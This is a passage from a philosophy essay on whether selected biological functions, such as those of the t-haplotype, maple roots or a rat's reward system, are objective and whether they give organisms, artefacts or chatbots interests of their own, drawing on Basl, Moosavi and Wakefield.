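Li's condition also separates two effects of the t-haplotype. A male with one copy may be in no danger from the distortion in his testes, whereas an embryo with two copies dies of the mutations that the haplotype carries. The embryo's death gives us a reason to say that the damaged genes ought to work, but the father's life gives us no similar reason to count the distortion as a failure. An account that starts from the whole living animal can reasonably leave the distortion out, but then it doesn't explain why the haplotype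 is there, because the distortion is what keeps it in the population.

### Does the observer choose the standard?

If a standard is relative to a process, it may seem to depend on our interests. In Cummins's theory, an observer chooses the capacity that a part helps to explain. Winning repeats Bigelow and Pargetter's objection that organs would have had their functions even if nobody had been there to take an interest in them.

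A selection process doesn't depend on an observer in this way. The t-haplotype was spreading by disabling rival sperm long before there were geneticists. A geneticist can choose to ask about competition among sperm or about the survival of embryos, but that choice doesn't determine what selection favoured. Once the question is chosen, the answer is fixed, except for the familiar problem of how to describe an effect. On this problem, Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the choice of which effect in a causal chain to call "the" function is partly conventional.

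Standards based on goals may be more exposed to the worry. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Larry Wright had said their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant, which can be shown with lamps. Selection probably favoured the movement for a different benefit that correlates with the light, such as avoiding predators. In a tank with a lamp and no predators, the movement would achieve the goal without performing its function. Okasha asks whether such goals are objective facts or something people project onto animals. A selection-history theorist need not settle this, because the function depends on what helped earlier plankton, not on whether plankton have goals.

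A further worry is that the number of processes may depend on how we choose to count them. Richard Dawkins distinguished genes, as replicators, from the organisms that carry them, as vehicles. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the replicators are genes that make deer swifter and the vehicles are the deer. If we track only genes, competition among sperm and the death of embryos are both just causes of change in the t-haplotype's frequency. We could then describe a single process with one net result, and the two standards might seem to come from our way of counting.

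But the causes can change independently, however we count them. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so that over 80 per cent of an affected male's offspring are female. Another gene, *Nmy*, makes small RNA molecules that silence *Dox* and restore an equal ratio. A similar suppressor gene in mice could stop the competition among sperm without repairing the mutations that kill embryos. An experimenter can also train a rat with a different reward, which changes what its presses are for by the learned standard but not what its reward system evolved to do. This independence is a good reason to count two processes in each case.

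### Is there an overall verdict?

One gene often prevails in a conflict with another, but this does not show that its standard was the right one to use. Most of the genome gains nothing from a distorter, so selection tends to favour genes elsewhere that suppress it. When *Nmy* silences *Dox*, *Nmy* has performed its function and *Dox* has not. If a mutation later allowed *Dox* to escape the silencing, *Dox* would succeed and *Nmy* would fail.

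People can reach an overall verdict by bringing in their own aims. A farmer who wants seed has a reason to avoid maize with two copies of the abnormal chromosome 10. Someone who wants fewer mice may welcome the t-haplotype, which kills some of them before birth. The two can still agree about what selection favoured.

Etxeberria (2016) argues in *Biological Organization and Pathology* that medicine also needs more than biological facts. Biology helps doctors find out what is happening in a body, but calling a condition a disease requires judging it bad or undesirable in light of the patient's experience and opportunities. Etxeberria also argues that there are many ways of being healthy and many ways for things to go wrong. Similarly, a vet who finds a rat starving beside a bottle of saccharin would take the bottle away because the rat needs food, without first having to show that its evolved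 standard outranks the learned one.

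## Whether a selected function gives its bearer an interest

A vet who takes saccharin away from a starving rat does it for the rat's sake. Rats can suffer, so hardly anyone doubts that starving is bad for them. A maple tree presumably feels nothing, but people also say that acid is bad for maples. If that is literally true, something other than feeling must make it true, and several environmental philosophers have proposed that selected functions do. But the thin sense in which functions are normative only lets us say that a poisoned root has failed, not that the failure is bad for the tree.

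### From functions to welfare

Biocentrists hold that all living things have interests, and that people should take these interests into account when deciding how to act. To have an interest, in this debate, is just to be something that events can benefit or harm. According to Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, biocentrists usually defend the claim by saying that organisms are directed towards goals. Kenneth Goodpaster pointed to the way plants maintain and heal themselves, and Paul Taylor called each organism a centre of life that pursues its own good. Others, including Gary Varner, have based the goals on natural selection. For a maple, the argument goes like this:

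1. Natural selection favoured the roots of ancestral maples for absorbing water and nutrients.
2. Absorbing them is therefore what the roots are for, and it serves the tree's ends, such as growth and survival.
3. Whatever promotes an organism's ends is good for it, and whatever frustrates them is bad for it.
4. So water is good for the maple, and acid that damages its roots is bad for it.

These ends come from the trees' history of selection, so they are not just a projection of what people want from trees. Joel Feinberg thought that claims about what is good for a plant are really claims about what is good for people or other sentient beings. But gardeners buy weedkiller because it is bad for weeds, which is hard to explain if "bad for weeds" only means bad for gardeners.

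Step 3 is the most controversial. Defenders distinguish *having* an interest from *taking* an interest. Quitting may be in a smoker's interest even if she doesn't care about quitting, and they say that water is in a maple's interest in the same way. The comparison is not very strong, because the smoker is likely to suffer later if she keeps smoking, while a maple without water is not.

### The parity argument

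Basl and Sandler (2013), in *The good of non-sentient entities*, apply the argument to synthetic organisms. Suppose a laboratory builds a bacterium from scratch that is physically just like a wild one. Nutrients seem as good for the synthetic bacterium as for the wild one, although the synthetic one has its parts because designers chose them. If a history of designers' choices can give a bacterium a welfare, it is hard to see why it could not do the same for a car, since engineers chose its wheels for what wheels do. Basl and Sandler conclude that ordinary artefacts also have a good of their own. This conflicts with what Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, calls a central dogma of environmental ethics, that organisms have interests which deserve moral consideration and artefacts do not.

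Taylor had tried to exclude artefacts by saying that a machine's goals are derivative, whereas a living thing's are original. Basl and Sandler reply that "derivative" could mean two things, and that neither excludes only artefacts. It could mean that the thing exists only because people wanted to use it. That is also true of a field of corn, but a drought would be bad for the corn even if the farmer had abandoned the field. Or it could mean that we have to mention someone's intentions to explain the thing's ends. But parents may influence their child's choice of career, and a promotion in that career would still benefit the child.

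The example of the child doesn't help much, because the child *wants* the promotion, which is reason enough to think it benefits her. The corn is a better comparison, but only for people who already think that plants have a welfare. The argument therefore supports only the conditional claim that if organisms without feelings have interests because of their functions, then so do machines without feelings. Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, calls this the Comparable Welfare Thesis. One can accept it and conclude that neither kind of thing has interests. Feinberg used artefacts in this way to argue that plants have no interests.

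Basl thinks that making a thing intentionally gives it ends, even if natural selection could not. On that view, chatbots and toasters both have interests because people made them intentionally, whether or not training a neural network is a kind of selection.

### Why Basl gives these interests no weight

Basl calls interests that come from functions *teleo interests*. He contrasts them with psychological interests, which require the capacity for attitudes such as liking or minding something. A being that could see colours but had no reaction to them would be no worse off in the dark. Basl thinks even sensations we call painful would not harm a being that could not mind them.

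In 2014 Basl saw no evidence that machines such as IBM's Watson or Apple's Siri had attitudes. He added that if they did, nobody could tell whether a computer enjoyed running its program or hated it, so people would have an excuse for ignoring its wishes. This part of the case is dated, because chatbots now talk at length about their preferences, and their answers aren't scripted as Siri's were. However, the models learned to talk from what people have written about themselves, so it is doubtful how far their answers are evidence of attitudes.

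Basl's argument about teleo interests is not dated in this way. He gives two reasons for disregarding these interests in practice. People mostly use machines for what the machines are for, so people's interests rarely conflict with the machines' teleo interests. When they do, legitimate psychological interests always take precedence. For example, someone who takes steps not to have children frustrates a function of their own body and does nothing wrong. To show that the number of teleo interests at stake makes no difference, Basl imagines biologists who could learn something about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them. He thinks the experiment would be permissible if it had no other bad effects. He concludes that people do nothing wrong to their computers by recycling them.

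Moosavi is not convinced, because people sometimes use machines for purposes the designers did not intend, and Basl does not explain why even a passing whim should outweigh a genuine interest. Relying on examples is also a problem. In a later book, Basl imagined the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artefacts before she dies. It seems clear that she has no duty to spare them, but Moosavi points out that this could be either because they have no interests or because their interests carry no weight.

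The same doubt applies to Basl's example of contraception. If blocking a function were in itself bad for its bearer, a couple who want no children would lose something by preventing a pregnancy, even if the loss were small and worth it. Many such couples would say they lose nothing. This is easier to explain if the function never gave them an interest.

### Ways to reject the conclusion

One could try to attribute interests to plants but not cars by restricting which histories count. Varner accepts only functions that come from natural selection. This also excludes the synthetic bacterium, and Moosavi notes that Varner doesn't explain why natural selection should matter to whether a thing can be harmed. The restriction may also exclude too little, if populations of clay crystals can undergo natural selection.

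Following the organisational account, we could require that the thing maintain itself. A maple replaces its leaves and seals its wounds, whereas a car rusts until someone repairs it. This requirement treats the two bacteria alike, as it should. But some things that maintain themselves have no welfare. Moosavi cites Garson's example of panic disorder. An attack makes a person watch anxiously for new bodily sensations, which helps bring on further attacks. The person also avoids places where attacks have happened, and so has fewer chances to learn that the fears were false. Garson argues that the disorder meets the conditions of the organisational account, because its parts make distinct contributions to keeping it going. Yet nobody thinks a therapist who cures the disorder has harmed it. Self-maintenance does not seem necessary for welfare either, since a patient on a ventilator cannot keep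 herself alive but can still be better or worse off.

Peter Singer and other philosophers hold that only conscious beings have interests. This excludes cars, crystals and panic disorder, but it also means treating "acid is bad for maples" as a figure of speech. Basl replies that on objective-list theories of welfare, certain things are good for people whatever they feel about them. He compares two men whose lives are the same except that one has a faithful wife and the other's wife deceives him without his ever finding out. The first seems to have the better life. But Basl accepts that this kind of good may be available only to beings with certain mental capacities, so the example does not show that maples have interests.

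A more basic objection is that a trait can perform its function without benefiting its bearer. In Burelli's example, a polar bear at the equator dies of heatstroke while its fur performs its function of retaining heat. Basl's later book defines an organism's ends as whatever was selected for, at the level of individual organisms, among its ancestors. Retaining heat and surviving would presumably both be ends of the bear, so the fur is good for it in one way and bad in another. The fur is obviously bad for the bear overall, but to say so we have to rank survival above retaining heat, and the history of selection does not provide that ranking.

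Moosavi objects to any attempt to derive a benefit from a causal history. The fact that hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped does not imply that pumping is good for anyone, unless we also assume that it is good for hearts or their owners to exist. Basl mentions a related view, on which teleo interests are only *relative* goods. Oil is good for an engine in the sense that it helps the engine run, and water is good for a maple in the sense that it helps the maple grow. On this view, neither statement implies that the engine or the maple has a welfare. This fits the thin sense of "normative" well, and it explains why people say such things about both trees and cars without being concerned about the welfare of cars.

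#### Functions that presuppose a beneficiary

Moosavi thinks biocentrists can do better by replacing the selected-effects theory with a value-based theory of function, such as Mark Bedau's or Peter McLaughlin's. On these theories, a part has a function only if its working is good for someone or something. The function is therefore evidence that something with interests is present, not the source of those interests. A knife is for cutting because cutting is useful to people, so people are the beneficiaries. A wild tree's roots can have a function even if no one outside the tree benefits, so Moosavi concludes that the beneficiary must be the tree.

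This explains the difference between trees and knives, but someone who denies that trees have interests can use the same premise to argue for the opposite conclusion. If functions require a beneficiary, and nothing can benefit without feelings, then the roots of a tree that is no use to any sentient creature have no function in this sense. They would still have a selected effect, since absorbing water explains why trees have roots. Moosavi acknowledges that the original argument only brings out a commitment people may already have, and that it depends on the value-based theory, which those who define functions by selection alone cannot accept.

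### Writing on AI welfare

Recent work on whether AI systems could have welfare mostly starts from their possible minds rather than their functions. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally in the near future, because they may be conscious or agents in a demanding sense. Neither reason depends on what training selected. Some of this work assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states interact, but "function" there means roughly causal role.

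Selected functions could still matter indirectly. If an agent's welfare depends on whether it gets what it wants, then on teleosemantic theories it depends partly on the history of the agent's inner states, because that history determines what the agent wants. But the agent's interest would then come from its desire. Many parts of a trained network may have functions without the network wanting anything.

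### Harmful dysfunction

Medicine gives some support for keeping the failure of a function separate from harm. In *The Concept of Mental Disorder* (1992), Jerome Wakefield defined a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. On this analysis, a person's condition is a disorder if and only if

- it results from the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function, which is an effect that belongs to the evolutionary explanation of why the mechanism exists and has the structure it has, and
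- it causes the person some harm, or deprives the person of a benefit, by the standards of the person's culture.

The first condition is a selection-history account of malfunction, and the second is a value judgement. A case can meet one condition without meeting the other. Someone who cannot read because they never went to school is worse off for it in a literate society, but they have no disorder because nothing inside them has failed. The failure of one kidney may do no harm, and Wakefield noted that surgeons who take a kidney from a living donor do not think they are giving the donor a disorder, although human bodies are designed to have two.

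The same dysfunction can harm one person and not another. Blocked fallopian tubes prevent a woman from conceiving whether or not she wants children. The blockage deprives her of something important if she wants them, but it may make no difference to her life if she doesn't and it causes no pain or illness. If dysfunction were already bad for its bearer, as the argument from functions to welfare implies, Wakefield's second condition, harm, would add little.

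One can accept this division without accepting that a culture's standards determine what counts as harm. A community might see nothing wrong with an infection that leaves most of its children tired and weak, but the children would still be worse off. Wakefield was writing about people, but botanists also speak of diseased elms, and elms have no culture. A biocentrist could say that the disease harms the elm, while someone who rejects plant welfare could say that "disease" in elms means little more than a dysfunction or an infection. Wakefield's analysis does not settle which view is right, but it does show that a selection-history account of malfunction can be useful in medicine without being an account of what is good for anyone.

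### Whose interest is at stake

Moosavi also asks *who* benefits when a part performs its function. Eyes are for seeing, but the animal benefits, not its eyes. A Merino sheep's legs serve the sheep, while breeders gave it long wool for people's benefit. Asking who benefits also helps with items that fall under conflicting standards, because each standard may have a different beneficiary, or none.

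A honeybee dies when it stings, so if the sting benefits anything, it benefits the colony. When the t-haplotype disables rival sperm, the father gains nothing. Calling this good for the haplotype would only be another way of saying that there are more copies of it.

Both standards apply to the same animal when a rat presses a lever for saccharin, but we can't tell from either verdict how the rat is doing. A well-fed rat enjoys the sweet taste and loses almost nothing, although its press fails by the evolved standard just as a starving rat's does. Basl's rule that psychological interests come first doesn't favour the saccharin even when the rat is starving, because hunger is as much a part of its experience as the taste.

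Pattern K in the chatbot may benefit a student who wants the right answer or the quiz company that wants a tempting wrong one. Either might have reason to complain if an engineer damaged K. Whether the chatbot would be worse off depends on whether anything matters to it, and we cannot find that out from the history of K.
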